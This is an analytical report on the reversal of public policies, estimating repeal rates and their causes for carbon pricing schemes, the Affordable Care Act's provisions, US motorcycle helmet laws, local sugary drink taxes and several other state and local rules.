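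The overall 13% figure understates the long-run risk because many of the schemes are young. Of the 87 surviving schemes, 38 started in 2020 or later, and 13 of those started in 2025 or 2026. The surviving schemes have been in force for about ten years on average.

The surviving schemes have been in force for a total of about 880 years. The dashboard gives no end dates for the abolished schemes, but whether most of them ended almost immediately or lasted until 2026, schemes were abolished at a rate of between 1.3 and 1.5% a year. This is slightly higher than the 1% a year that Patashnik reports for the termination of young federal programs. At a constant rate of 1.3 to 1.5%, about 12 to 14% of schemes would end within ten years and 23 to 26% within twenty.

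But this rate fits almost no individual place, because most of the abolitions were in Canada. Outside Canada, governments have abolished only two schemes, Australia's and one in the Mexican state of Baja California, in about 830 years of combined operation. That is a rate of 0.24% a year, or about 5% over twenty years. In Canada the rate has been at least 7% a year. The 11 Canadian abolitions happened within one federation, often in response to the same national argument, so they provide much less evidence than 11 independent cases would.

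In some of the Canadian cases, a new scheme replaced the old one. Alberta's trading system for industry appears in the list three times, under programs that started in 2007, 2018 and 2020, and the World Bank counts the first two as abolished. Large emitters in Alberta still pay for carbon, so the number of schemes that governments ended without a direct successor is closer to 11 than 13.

The list also omits some reversals. If a legislature enacts a carbon price and repeals it before anyone has to comply, the scheme never counts as implemented. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a trading system shared by several north-eastern US states, has a single entry, so the total would not change if one state left. When the United Kingdom left the EU's trading system and opened its own in 2021, the number of abolitions did not change.

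The count also excludes dilution. Britain introduced a minimum carbon price for electricity generators in 2013 and planned to raise it to £30 a tonne by 2020. St John and Swoboda report that the government decided to cap it at £18 from 2016 because European permit prices had stayed low. Generators still pay the tax, but the rate remained £18 in 2026.

India and Japan started national emissions trading systems in 2026, and *Developments in carbon pricing in 2024 and 2025* (OECD, 2025) lists Brazil and Türkiye among the countries developing one. The EU's original trading system remains in force, with a carbon price of €73 a tonne. Its planned second system, for fuel used in buildings and road transport, was still under development in 2026. It will put a carbon cost on heating and driving across most of Europe, so it may be a harder political test than the first.

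### Ontario and the Canadian fuel charge

Ontario's emissions trading system started in 2017, and a newly elected provincial government cancelled it in 2018. Since 2022 the province has priced carbon again through a separate system for industry, which covers 24% of Ontario's emissions at CAN$95 a tonne.

Canada's federal government introduced two carbon prices of its own in 2019, a charge on fuels that consumers buy and a trading system for industrial emitters. It cut the fuel charge to zero from April 2025 and kept the industrial system. The cut to zero was a nullification, although the World Bank lists the charge as abolished. Global revenue from carbon taxes fell by 20% in 2025 to US$27 billion, largely because of Canada's cut, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*. That implies a drop of nearly US$7 billion.

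All seven carbon taxes that Canadian governments introduced are now gone. Eight of the country's 12 trading systems remain, and two of the four that ended were earlier versions of Alberta's current system. The surviving systems mostly cover industry.

### Two ballot measures that failed

Opponents of carbon pricing have also asked voters to end it. In 2010, Proposition 23 would have suspended California's climate law two years before the state's trading system started. In 2024, Initiative 2117 would have repealed Washington State's system in its second year. Voters rejected both measures by wide margins, and both systems are still running. In 2025, California's system raised US$3.1 billion and Washington's raised US$1.6 billion.

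Unlike an election, a ballot measure puts a single law to the voters. Abbott's government said the 2013 election had given it a mandate to repeal the carbon price, but Australians were choosing a whole government, and some may have voted for the Coalition in spite of its climate policy. Still, California and Washington both lean heavily Democratic, and a similar measure in a more evenly divided state might well have passed.

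These cases, together with Australia, Ontario and the Canadian fuel charge, make five well-known attempts to undo a carbon price, and three succeeded. That 60% is not a reliable estimate of how often such attempts succeed, because these are the cases people remember and the World Bank does not list failed campaigns.

### Household costs or party politics?

The Canadian record suggests that carbon prices are easier to undo when households can see what they pay. Drivers see the price of petrol whenever they fill up. Industrial systems are less visible, and they cost companies less than the headline price implies because governments give out many of the permits free. Alberta's price is CAN$95 a tonne, more than twice Quebec's CAN$40, but Alberta raised only CAN$466 million in 2025. Quebec, which auctions permits and also covers transport and heating fuels, raised CAN$1.1 billion. Industrial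 pricing may have survived partly because its opponents had less to gain from ending it.

However, carbon pricing schemes as a whole do not fit this explanation neatly. Worldwide, governments have abolished carbon taxes only slightly more often than trading systems. Australia charged companies, but it still repealed its scheme because the cost reached household electricity bills. Quebec, California and Washington put a price on transport fuel, and their systems have survived. Norway and Sweden have taxed carbon since 1991, and their rates of US$170 and US$155 a tonne are now among the highest in the world. Both taxes apply to transport and buildings, so households have paid them for 35 years.

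Party politics is the strongest alternative explanation. In both Australia and Ontario, repeal came soon after a party opposed to the scheme took power, as Ragusa and Birkhead's findings on Congress would predict. But a change of government alone is not enough. St John and Swoboda mention reports that in 2014 Abbott suggested an alliance of conservative governments against carbon pricing, and that Britain and New Zealand turned him down. Both countries had conservative prime ministers, and both kept their carbon prices. The Australian scheme was at risk because one of the two main parties had promised to abolish it before it began.

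The end of Canada's fuel charge is harder to explain by a change of government, because the Liberals had introduced the charge and were still in power when they set its rate to zero. But they had a new prime minister, an election was weeks away, and the Conservatives had campaigned against the charge for years. The Liberals may have set the rate to zero so that the Conservatives could no longer use the charge as an election issue. If so, party competition explains the timing, and the visibility of the cost helps to explain why the Liberals removed the consumer charge but kept the industrial price.

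## The Affordable Care Act: a failed repeal and a penalty set to zero

The US Congress cut the penalty for going without health insurance to zero seven years before Canada did the same to its fuel charge. Republicans had spent most of the previous decade trying to repeal the whole Affordable Care Act, in one of the three large domestic repeal drives that Mayhew and Yan identified. That drive failed, but some of the Act's many separate parts are gone.

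The Act became law in March 2010, and its main coverage provisions took effect in 2014. Its federal standards require insurers to sell and renew policies even if the customer is ill. It created online exchanges where people without insurance from an employer can buy a plan, and it gives many of them a tax credit towards the premium. It also pays most of the cost when a state opens Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, to adults with incomes up to 138% of the poverty level. The individual mandate required most people to hold insurance or pay a penalty. Without some pressure to buy insurance, healthy people could wait until they fell ill, leaving insurers with the most expensive customers.

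Taxes on health companies and cuts in Medicare spending were supposed to cover the cost. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Actions to Modify the Affordable Care Act in the 111th-115th Congresses* (2018), official forecasters in 2011 expected the Act to insure 34 million more people by 2021 and reduce federal deficits by $210 billion over ten years.

### Seven years of repeal votes

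Republicans won the House of Representatives in 2010 and passed a full repeal bill in January 2011, by 245 votes to 189. They passed full repeal again in 2012, 2013 and 2015, but the Senate passed none of these bills.

Press counts of Republican attempts to repeal or curb the Act had reached 70 by mid-2017, but most were much narrower than full repeal. The Congressional Research Service lists 52 bills that passed the House between January 2011 and June 2018 and would have changed the Act's health provisions. Only four would have repealed it entirely. Some of the others did little to weaken the Act, such as a bill to protect volunteer firefighters that passed 415 to 0. None of the 52 became law on its own, but Congress later included parts of some in other laws.

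Congress passed a partial repeal once while Barack Obama was president. It would have removed the individual mandate, a similar mandate on employers and a tax on expensive employer health plans. The Senate approved it by 52 to 47 in December 2015, Obama vetoed it in January 2016, and the House failed to override the veto. Republicans had expected the veto, so they could vote for the bill without being held responsible for its effects.

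In 2017 Republicans had a president who would sign a repeal, but agreeing on one became much harder. In May the House voted 217 to 213 to repeal most of the Act. In late July the Senate rejected a replacement by 43 to 57 and then a much smaller bill, the "skinny repeal", by 49 to 51. Three Republicans, Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski and John McCain, joined every Democrat in voting against the smaller bill. In September Senate leaders gave up on one last version without a vote.

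### Why the penalty was easier to remove

President Trump then pressed Congress to end the mandate in that autumn's tax bill, calling it "very unfair and unpopular", as NPR's *CBO* (2017) reported. Kevin Brady, who chaired the House tax committee, was reluctant to add health policy to the bill. Senator Tom Cotton had argued that the mandate belonged there because the Supreme Court had treated it as a tax and people paid the penalty with their tax returns, according to AJMC. The final bill cut the penalty to zero from 2019, and Trump signed it on 22 December 2017.

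The law left the requirement to hold insurance in place because Republicans passed it through budget reconciliation. This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority, without the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, but only for measures that affect the budget. Changing the amount of the penalty met that condition, but repealing the requirement itself or the rules on insurers probably would not have.

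This doesn't explain why the other attempts failed, because the July 2017 bills also used reconciliation and needed only a simple majority.

A better explanation is that repealing more of the Act would have taken something away from millions of people. In January 2017, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of bills for Congress, calculated that the vetoed bill would leave 18 million more people uninsured in its first year and 32 million more by 2026. CBO's *Repealing the Individual Health Insurance Mandate* forecast that ending the mandate alone would leave 4 million more people uninsured in 2019 and 13 million more in 2027, and raise premiums by about 10% for people who buy their own insurance. But CBO expected this mainly because healthier people would choose not to buy a policy. Politicians could describe that choice as freedom from a fine, but could not easily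 describe losing Medicaid that way.

CBO estimated that ending the mandate would lower federal deficits by $338 billion over ten years, because the government would subsidize fewer people. KFF Health News' *Repealing Individual Mandate Would Do Less To Chip Away At Deficit* reported that Republicans were considering repeal as a way to pay for their tax cuts. The savings depended on the same forecast fall in coverage that Democrats cited as an argument against the change.

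CBO warned in the same document that it was revising its methods and that the new ones would probably show smaller effects on coverage and the budget. It published the old-method figures because Congress was already considering the change. If the mandate had less effect than CBO thought, the change would save less than Congress was counting on.

Partial changes have another advantage over repeal. Ragusa points out in *Undoing Past Policies* that supporters of full repeal can offer undecided legislators only a return to the previous law, while sponsors of an amendment can bargain over its contents.

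### What happened after the penalty ended

CBO later lowered its forecast for 2019 to 3 million more uninsured people, according to the Commonwealth Fund. The share of adults without insurance rose from 12.3% in 2016–18 to 15.0% in 2019 in national survey data reported in *Changes in Coverage and Cost-Related Delays in Care for Latino Individuals*.

However, this before-and-after comparison also reflects everything else that changed. The Trump administration had cut spending on outreach. The increase was largest among Latino adults, from 25.0% to 30.1%, and some of them may have avoided public programs because they feared immigration consequences. Hong and Hopkins (2026) conclude in *The role of nonfinancial factors in the Congressional Budget Office's health insurance coverage projections* that such fears have a large effect on enrollment in immigrant households.

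Evidence from California isolates the penalty's effect a little better. *Assessment of Churn in Coverage Among California’s Health Insurance Marketplace Enrollees* found that marketplace customers who knew Congress had repealed the mandate were 1.7 percentage points more likely to drop their plan and go uninsured than those who did not know. Customers who follow health law news may differ in other ways, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap.

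Researchers still disagree about how much the mandate increased insurance coverage while it was in force. The economist Matthew Fiedler studied people with incomes above four times the poverty level, who did not qualify for subsidies at the time. Brookings reports that their uninsured rate fell by between 20% and almost 40% after 2014, depending on the data source, and subsidies could not have caused that drop. From this evidence he estimated that about 8 million more people would have been uninsured in 2016 without the mandate, according to Healthcare Dive. But the rules on insurers also took effect in 2014 and would have brought in some people whom insurers had previously turned away.

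Hong and Hopkins, who work at CBO, now describe the mandate's effect as much smaller than the agency had projected. They classify it as "very small", meaning it changed the share of eligible people who enroll by less than one percentage point. Fiedler's estimate of 8 million is much larger, at about 3% of Americans under 65.

Both are compatible with the fact that the insurance market did not collapse. Supporters of the Act had feared a "death spiral", in which healthy people leave, premiums rise and more healthy people leave. A year after the penalty ended, the market for individual policies was still stable and profitable, according to an analysis described in *Individual mandate*. Trump claimed to have "repealed the core of disastrous Obamacare", as the Canton Repository's *Obamacare survives death of ‘individual mandate’* (2019) reported, but the penalty turned out not to be the core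 of the Act, which was most likely the subsidies.

No one can properly test the forecast of 13 million for 2027, because Congress made the subsidies much more generous in 2021. Chatlani reports in *Percentage of people without health insurance is growing* that by 2025 the national uninsured rate was 8%, half its 2010 level.

Some states replaced the federal penalty with their own. New Jersey adopted a mandate soon after the tax law passed, Massachusetts already had one, and other states were considering it, according to The Fiscal Times. These laws preserved the mandate for only part of the population, but they show that states can still enact a rule after the federal version is nullified.

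Opponents also tried to use the zero penalty to overturn the rest of the Act. Texas and other states argued that a penalty of zero could not be a tax, that the mandate was therefore unconstitutional, and that the whole Act was invalid without it. A federal judge in Texas agreed in 2018. In June 2021 the Supreme Court dismissed the case, *California v. Texas*, by seven votes to two. The majority held that the challengers had no right to sue because nobody was enforcing the mandate, so it had not injured them. The Court did not decide whether the mandate was still constitutional.

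### Which provisions survived

The table tracks the Act's best-known provisions. The dates up to June 2018 come from the Congressional Research Service, and the entries for the three industry taxes show their status as of that month.

| Provision | What it did | What happened | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1099 reporting rule | Made businesses report payments of more than $600 a year to any supplier of goods | Repealed | April 2011 |
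| Free-choice vouchers | Made some employers give workers money to buy a plan on an exchange | Repealed | April 2011 |
| CLASS program | Offered voluntary insurance for long-term care | Repealed | January 2013 |
| Cap on deductibles | Limited what members of small-group plans paid before their insurance began | Repealed | April 2014 |
| Automatic enrollment | Made employers with more than 200 workers enroll new full-time staff | Repealed | November 2015 |
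| Mandate penalty | Charged people who went without insurance | Nullified | December 2017, from 2019 |
| Independent Payment Advisory Board | Was meant to restrain Medicare spending | Repealed | February 2018 |
| Tax on high-cost plans | Taxed expensive employer insurance | Delayed from 2018 to 2020, then to 2022 | December 2015 and January 2018 |
| Medical device tax | Taxed sales of devices | Suspended for 2016–2019 | December 2015 and January 2018 |
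| Annual fee on insurers | Charged health insurers | Suspended for 2017 and 2019 | December 2015 and January 2018 |
| Rules on insurers | Let people buy and renew a policy | In force | – |
| Exchanges and original tax credits | Provide subsidized private plans | In force, with tighter eligibility | Changes from 2027 |
| Medicaid expansion | Covers more adults on low incomes | In force, diluted | Changes from 2027 |

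Obama signed the first five repeals. LegBranch noted in 2010 that Democrats were already discussing ending the 1099 rule, so its repeal was closer to a correction than a defeat. The CLASS program and the vouchers had never started, so repealing them took no benefits away from anyone.

The 1099 rule was also the only one of these provisions that Congress removed with a separate law. Congress removed the others through larger budget, tax or Medicare laws. In November 2017, for instance, the House passed a separate bill to abolish the payment board. That bill went no further, but Congress abolished the board in a budget law three months later. It had already taken back some of the board's money in six other laws. A legislator who would never vote to repeal the Act might still accept losing one provision in a budget deal that also kept the government open.

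The three industry taxes had few defenders outside the Treasury. In 2015 the House voted 280 to 140 to end the device tax, a wider margin than in any of its four votes for full repeal. Device makers had reason to follow the vote, but most people who would have gained from the revenue did not.

### Was the Act repealed?

If we count whole laws, the Act was not undone, and the rate is zero out of one. If we count the Act's ten titles (its main divisions), one was repealed, because the CLASS program made up all of Title VIII. Of the four parts meant to expand coverage, one no longer works.

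The share is much smaller when counted by individual provision. By June 2018 Congress had repealed eight provisions outright, including a few too minor for the table. It had also set the mandate penalty to zero and folded a Medicare payment adjustment into a new system. These ten provisions are about 0.8% of the 1,300 that Ragusa guessed the Act contained. The Congressional Research Service warns that its list of these changes may be incomplete, but doubling the count would still leave the share below 2%.

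The same repeal drive therefore gives a rate of 0%, 0.8%, 10% or 25%, depending on what is counted. The lowest figures can mislead because provisions differ greatly in importance, yet the mandate penalty and a reporting rule for office supplies each count once. The 25% figure gives the four main parts equal weight, although the mandate seems to have done less for coverage than the other three.

Of the parts of the Act that survive, the rules on insurers are the most useful for comparison with other regulation. They impose legal duties on a large, organized industry and are still in force after more than a decade. But the Act also subsidized millions of new customers for insurers, which gave them a reason to tolerate the rules. Most regulated companies have no such reason.

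### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In the 2024 elections Republicans regained the presidency and the Senate and kept the House. Ragusa observed that far fewer Republicans were talking about repeal than in 2017. He expected modest changes, partly because several Republican-leaning states, including Idaho, Oklahoma and North Carolina, had by then expanded Medicaid, and ending the expansion would hurt their residents.

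Congress kept the expansion but made it harder to stay enrolled. The 2025 Reconciliation Act, a large tax and spending law, requires many Medicaid recipients to show that they work or do community service for at least 80 hours a month. States must also recheck the eligibility of people covered by the expansion every six months instead of every twelve. Both changes begin in January 2027.

These rules are dilution under the definitions used here, but they could affect more people than the end of the mandate did. Hong and Hopkins report CBO's estimate that 2.9 million people will lose coverage in 2034 because they do not meet the work requirement, and another 2.8 million because they will not complete the extra paperwork, even though they meet the requirement or qualify for an exception. Before the law passed, CBO had expected the expansion to cover an average of 13.5 million adults a year over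 the decade.

Arkansas's experience with a work requirement from June 2018 to April 2019 gives these forecasts some support. One group of researchers found that coverage fell by more than 10 percentage points among the people subject to it. The evidence is thin because only Arkansas and Georgia have tried the policy.

The largest change in 2026 came on 1 January, when the more generous tax credits that Congress created in 2021 expired. A 2022 law had extended these temporary credits only to the end of 2025, according to KFF's *What We Know So Far About 2026 ACA Marketplace Enrollment, Premiums* (2026). Senate votes to save them failed. The original 2010 credits remain, so this was not a reversal of the Act. Opponents only had to prevent an extension, which is far easier than assembling a majority for repeal.

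Marketplace enrollment then fell from 22.1 million in February 2025 to 19.2 million a year later. The federal health department suggested that its crackdown on fraudulent enrollment might explain the drop, according to ABC11's *Millions drop Obamacare health coverage after subsidies expire and costs rise* (2026). According to KFF's *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* (2026), the number of people who signed up fell by only about a million, but sign-ups include people who never pay their first premium. That pattern fits both unaffordable premiums and fraud, because the first premium would go unpaid for people who cannot afford it and for fictitious enrollees.

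Survey evidence, which does not include fictitious customers, suggests that many of the losses were real. Chatlani reports that the uninsured rate among working-age adults rose from 8.9% in 2024 to 11.2% in 2026. In a follow-up survey of people who had marketplace plans in 2025, half of those who stayed in the marketplace said their health costs were "a lot higher", according to KFF's *Cost Concerns and Coverage Changes* (2026).

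More restrictions are due in 2027. Some legal immigrants will lose their tax credits, and the administration plans to remove 760,000 people whose enrollment it considers fraudulent. Average marketplace premiums are likely to rise by 13%, mostly because health care costs more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Affordable Care Act changes* (2026). KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026) reports that public opinion of the Act is still generally favorable, though divided by party.

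### A health law that Congress repealed within two years

Congress has fully repealed a major health law before. The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 protected people on Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, against very high medical bills. It passed with support from both parties, by 328 to 72 in the House and 86 to 11 in the Senate, and Ronald Reagan signed it. Congress repealed it in 1989, again with support from both parties.

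Econlib attributes the repeal to how the law raised money. Everyone on Medicare received the new protection, but only recipients with higher incomes paid the extra tax. These recipients were easy to mobilize and demanded repeal before the program had fully started. In 1989, angry older voters in Chicago surrounded the car of Dan Rostenkowski, who chaired the House tax committee, and he had to escape on foot while a television crew filmed him.

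The margin of passage did not predict how long either law would last. The Affordable Care Act passed without any Republican votes and has survived for 16 years, while the Medicare law had overwhelming support and lasted less than two. The timing of costs and benefits probably mattered more. In 1989 the people paying for the Medicare law already knew what it would cost them, and few people had yet received enough from it to defend it. By the time Republicans had the power to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017, its subsidies and Medicaid expansion had been running for three years. The mandate penalty, like the 1988 tax, was a visible charge on people who saw little in return.

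## State and local rules: helmets, sugary drinks, gig work and food labels

Opponents of a state or local rule often have more ways to undo it than opponents of the Affordable Care Act, who had to win in Congress. They can persuade the legislature or council that passed the rule to repeal it. In about half of the states, they can gather signatures to put the question to voters. They can also seek preemption by the state or Congress, as technology companies have done with state AI laws.

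A citizens' vote can take two forms. In a veto referendum, voters decide whether to keep a law the legislature has just passed. In an initiative, they decide whether to adopt a new law, which may cancel all or part of an old one.

| Rule | Enacted | Main opponents | Route | Time to reversal | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal motorcycle helmet laws | Mostly 1967–69; 47 states by 1975 | Riders' groups | Repeal by state legislatures | Usually 7 to 11 years | A duty for young riders in most states |
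| Cook County's sweetened drink tax | November 2016 | Drinks industry, shops | Repeal by the same county board | 11 months | Nothing |
| Vermont's labels for genetically engineered food | May 2014 | Food manufacturers | Preemption by Congress | 27 months | A looser national label |
| Seattle's employer tax | May 2018 | Amazon and other large employers | Repeal by the same council | 29 days | Nothing until a new tax in 2020 |
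| Missouri's paid sick leave | November 2024 | Business groups | Repeal by the state legislature | 8 months | The minimum wage rise from the same measure |
| California's AB 5, for app-based drivers | September 2019 | Ride-hailing and delivery companies | Initiative | 14 months | AB 5 for most other workers |

Only helmet laws and local drink taxes have complete lists, which are needed to calculate a reversal rate. The other four cases are well known because opponents won.

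### Helmet laws and the highway money

No state required motorcyclists to wear helmets before 1966. That year Congress passed the Highway Safety Act, and a federal standard issued under it in 1967 called for universal helmet laws, which cover riders of all ages. States that refused would lose part of their federal highway money. *Evaluation of Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal In Arkansas and Texas* (Preusser, Hedlund and Ulmer, 2000) reports that 47 states had complied by 1975.

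Some states repealed or narrowed their helmet laws even while doing so put the money at risk. Michigan repealed its law in 1968 and restored it the next year. Kansas and Oklahoma exempted riders aged 21 and over, then covered all riders again in 1972 and 1975 respectively. Illinois repealed its law in 1969, after the state supreme court found it unconstitutional, and never replaced it.

By 1976 the Department of Transportation was preparing to penalize Illinois, California and Utah, the three states without a universal helmet law, but Congress took away its power to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *Motorcycle Safety* attributes this partly to the approaching penalties, while the libertarian magazine *Reason* attributes it mainly to the states' resentment of federal mandates.

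Eight states repealed or narrowed their helmet laws in 1976, and 14 more did so in 1977. By the end of 1980, 28 of 47 had done so, or 60%, according to the state histories appended to the study by Preusser and colleagues. The study's main text gives 27, probably because it leaves out Nebraska, whose law nobody had ever enforced.

Only seven of those 28 states dropped the helmet requirement entirely. The other 21 kept it for some people, usually riders under 18. Even so, 60% is the better figure for the share of laws reversed, because a universal law exists to cover adults and the requirement had ended for most adult riders. A strict reading of the definitions used here would count those 21 changes as dilution and lower the share to 15%.

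Exempting adults also weakened the helmet requirement for young riders, because police can't easily tell a rider's age. After Texas exempted most adults in 1997, helmet use fell by about 10 percentage points among injured young riders, whom the law still covered.

### Why so many helmet laws fell

The riders' groups argued that adults should be free to take their own risks. Jones and Bayer, in *Paternalism and its discontents*, credit these groups with the repeals and present the history as liberty winning over strong medical evidence. Some groups also claimed that helmets block vision or injure the neck, but a 1991 review by Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office, found no evidence for this. The American Motorcyclist Association, though, encourages its members to wear helmets and objects only to laws that make adults wear them.

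Public support did not prevent the repeal of helmet laws. In a federal survey of vehicle occupants that the Congressional Research Service cites, 81% of respondents favored universal helmet laws, as did 51% of the motorcyclists surveyed. That survey came long after the 1970s repeals, but support was almost as high in states that had dropped their laws. Most supporters don't ride, so they would barely notice losing the law, whereas opponents who ride notice the helmet on every trip.

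None of this explains the timing of the repeals. Riders disliked helmet laws just as much in 1974, when states were still adopting them. But in 1976 states stopped needing a helmet law to protect their highway budgets. Many legislators had voted for one for that reason, and they now had little reason to resist the riders.

The rate of loss fell sharply after 1980. States had lost 28 of 47 laws in about five years, or roughly 17% of the remaining laws each year. Of the 19 states that still had their original requirement at the end of 1980, 12 have kept it ever since, a loss rate of only about 1% a year. The first wave had already removed the laws with the least local support.

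Universal helmet laws also appear vulnerable when states pass them without federal pressure. Seven states adopted or restored universal laws between 1982 and 1992, nearly all without a federal penalty, so they offer a rough test. Three later dropped them: Texas in 1997, Louisiana in 1999 and Nebraska in 2023. Louisiana brought its law back in 2004. Together these laws have been in force for about 220 years, so the rate at which states dropped them is about 1.3% a year. This is far below the rate of the late 1970s, but it still adds up to a serious risk over several decades.

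Congress tried again in 1991 with a weaker penalty. States that did not have both a helmet law and a seat belt law had to move some highway money into safety programs, but they did not lose it. Preusser and colleagues found that this had little effect. Only Maryland and California adopted universal helmet laws after 1991, and California's was already in progress. Another 23 states had seat belt laws but accepted the transfer rather than adopt a universal helmet law. Congress dropped the penalty in 1995, after lobbying by the Motorcycle Riders Foundation, and four states repealed their universal helmet laws over the next four years.

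The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Motorcycle helmet use laws* (2026) lists 17 states and the District of Columbia as having universal laws, which require all riders to wear helmets, in August 2026. The National Safety Council's *Motorcycle Helmets* (2026) counts 30 states with laws that cover only some riders and three with no law. When Nebraska became the latest state to exempt most adults, Pluribus News' *Neb. adds to decades-long helmet law roll back in states* reported that motorcycle deaths had recently reached a 46-year high. Of the 47 states that had universal laws in 1975, 35 (74%) have since repealed or narrowed them at least once.

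### Deaths after repeal

In Arkansas and Texas, 97% of riders wore helmets under the universal laws. By May 1998, nine months after repeal, the share had fallen to 52% in Arkansas and 66% in Texas. Preusser and colleagues found that deaths among motorcycle operators rose between 1996 and 1998, the first full year after repeal, from 101 to 132 in Texas (31%) and from 19 to 23 in Arkansas (21%).

The Texas result is more convincing, because the number of registered motorcycles there hardly changed and operator deaths nationwide rose by only 7%. In Arkansas, deaths rose by four. Registrations there also rose by 28%, so deaths per registered motorcycle fell slightly, though this may mean little because the state's registration figures vary widely from year to year.

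Pooling many states gives better evidence. The 1991 federal review examined 20 studies that compared death rates with and without universal helmet laws, and in most of them the rates were 20 to 40% lower with the law. Several studies followed a state through adoption and repeal, and found that deaths fell when the law was adopted and rose by a similar amount when it was repealed. A general trend in road safety is unlikely to explain that pattern.

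The IIHS's *Lax helmet laws have killed more than 20,000 motorcyclists, study shows* estimates the deaths that universal laws in every state would have prevented. The yearly figure grew from 182 in 1976 to 673 in 2021. The estimate includes deaths in states that never repealed a universal law, such as California, which has the highest state total (2,536) and had no universal law until 1992.

### One drink tax in nine

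Local taxes on sugary drinks have lasted much better than helmet laws, although a wealthy industry opposes them. ChangeLab Solutions' *Sugar-Sweetened Beverage (SSB) Taxes Case Studies* (2026) lists eight US cities with such a tax: Boulder, Philadelphia, Seattle, and the California cities of Albany, Berkeley, Oakland, San Francisco and Santa Cruz. Distributors pay between one and two cents an ounce and often pass the cost on. A ninth locality, Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, also put a tax into force and is the only one of the nine to have repealed it.

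One of the nine taxes (11%) was repealed. The taxes have been in force for a combined 68 years or so, based on the start dates in Madsen (2021) plus Santa Cruz, so the repeal rate is about 1.5% a year. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single repeal, and the data are consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 8% a year.

The share of taxes undone also depends on which ones are counted. Including the Navajo Nation's 2% tax on junk food, which also covers sugary drinks, would lower it slightly. Including state taxes would raise it, since voters struck down a Maine tax on soft drinks, beer and wine in 2008 and a Washington State tax on soft drinks in 2010.

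Cook County's board passed its drink tax in November 2016, when its president, Toni Preckwinkle, broke a tie. The tax took effect on 2 August 2017. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017) reported that on 11 October the board voted 15 to 2 to repeal it from December. A commentary opposing the tax, also in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017), said that seven commissioners had switched sides and that polls showed more than 85% of residents opposed the tax. It also called the repeal the sixth rejection of a drink tax that year. The other five must have been failed proposals, since no other locality on the list has repealed a tax. Counting failed proposals with repeals makes existing taxes look much more likely to be repealed than they are.

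The American Beverage Association and local shops spent millions of dollars on television advertising against the tax. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2017) reported that the billionaire Michael Bloomberg funded an equally expensive campaign for it, so money alone doesn't explain the result. A retrospective analysis cited in *The Instrumental Role of Strategic Communication to Counter Industry Marketing Responses* attributes the result to a media backlash, inconsistent messages and the lack of a campaign in favor of the tax. The last point seems to contradict Pew, unless Bloomberg's money arrived too late. *Evaluation of Changes in Beverage Prices and Volume Sold* offers some support for that explanation, noting that health was not at the forefront of the case for the tax before it began.

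The design of Cook County's Sweetened Beverage Tax probably hurt it as well. It applied to retail sales of all sweetened drinks, while distributors pay the surviving taxes, which reach shoppers through the shelf price. The county expected to raise $200 million a year, so many residents must have noticed the tax. Prices and sales returned to their earlier levels within eight months after the tax ended, and the county had to fill the gap in its budget.

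Voters had approved the taxes in most of the places that kept them, including Boulder and all five Californian cities. Philadelphia and Seattle have also kept taxes that their councils adopted, so a public vote isn't essential, but it makes repeal harder for a council member to justify. In 2014 Berkeley became the first US city to adopt such a tax, and nearly 80% of voters chose to renew it in 2024.

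### California's bar on new taxes

The drinks industry had more success preventing taxes than repealing them. In 2018 it backed a California ballot measure that would have required local governments to win two-thirds of the vote for any new tax, which threatened funding for much more than health programs. According to *Examining the Role and Strategies of Advocacy Coalitions*, industry representatives offered to withdraw the measure if legislators supported a state bill, AB 1838. The legislature passed the bill, which bars new local taxes on groceries, including drinks, until 2031.

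The bargain left California's four existing taxes in place, so AB 1838 does not count as a reversal. It may still have helped the industry more than repealing one of them would have. Seven of the nine localities adopted their taxes in 2016 and 2017, and no more did so until 2024.

Under the state's ban on local drink taxes, a city with its own charter would lose all its sales tax revenue if it adopted such a tax and a court upheld it. In *Cultiva La Salud v. State of California* (2023), the California Court of Appeal struck down that penalty but left the ban in place. Santa Cruz voters then approved a drink tax in November 2024, despite more than $1 million in opposition spending, and the industry sued. *Sugary drinks tax gets a win, unequal access to California's beaches* (Malsbury and Brown, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the challenge had failed. If that result stands, other charter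 cities may be able to ignore the ban as well.

### Vermont's food labels

Preemption can also displace a law that is already in effect. In May 2014 Vermont became the first state to require labels on genetically engineered food without waiting for other states. Connecticut and Maine had passed similar laws, but those would take effect only if enough neighboring states did the same. Food manufacturers sued Vermont but failed to get a court order blocking the law before it took effect.

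Vermont's labeling law took effect on 1 July 2016, with fines of up to $1,000 a day for each product. The state has fewer than 700,000 people, but manufacturers sell the same packages across the country, and some large companies had already decided to label nationwide. Each additional state with its own rule would have made it harder to use the same packaging everywhere. The industry had wanted Congress to make labeling voluntary, and when that failed it accepted a mandatory national standard that overrode state rules.

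President Obama signed the federal law on 29 July, four weeks after Vermont's took effect. It lets companies disclose the information in words, with a symbol or through a code that shoppers scan with a phone. It sets no fines for violations, and companies did not have to comply until 2022.

Congress displaced all three state labeling laws, so the reversal rate by that count is 100%. But it also created a national labeling requirement that probably would not exist without Vermont's law. The national requirement is weaker than the law supporters wanted, though it also covers shoppers in the other 49 states.

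### Seattle's employer tax and Missouri's sick leave

Seattle's council passed its employer tax unanimously on 14 May 2018. Companies with annual revenue above $20 million would have paid $275 per employee, and the tax would have raised about $47 million a year for housing and homelessness services. Amazon, the city's largest private employer, had paused planning for a new tower before the vote. After it, businesses began collecting signatures for a November referendum.

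The council repealed the tax on 12 June by seven votes to two, before any company had paid it. Some members still supported the tax but saw little point in spending months on a referendum campaign they expected to lose.

In 2020 the council passed a different payroll tax on large companies with highly paid staff. It has survived and raises more than $200 million a year, several times what the first tax would have raised. The 2018 repeal was complete, but it protected employers for only about two years.

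In November 2024 almost 58% of Missouri voters supported Proposition A, which raised the minimum wage and required employers to provide paid sick leave. Business groups challenged it in court and lost. The legislature then repealed the sick leave requirement, which ended on 28 August 2025, less than four months after workers had begun to earn leave. Legislators kept the planned minimum wage increase to $15 an hour but canceled the inflation adjustments that would have followed.

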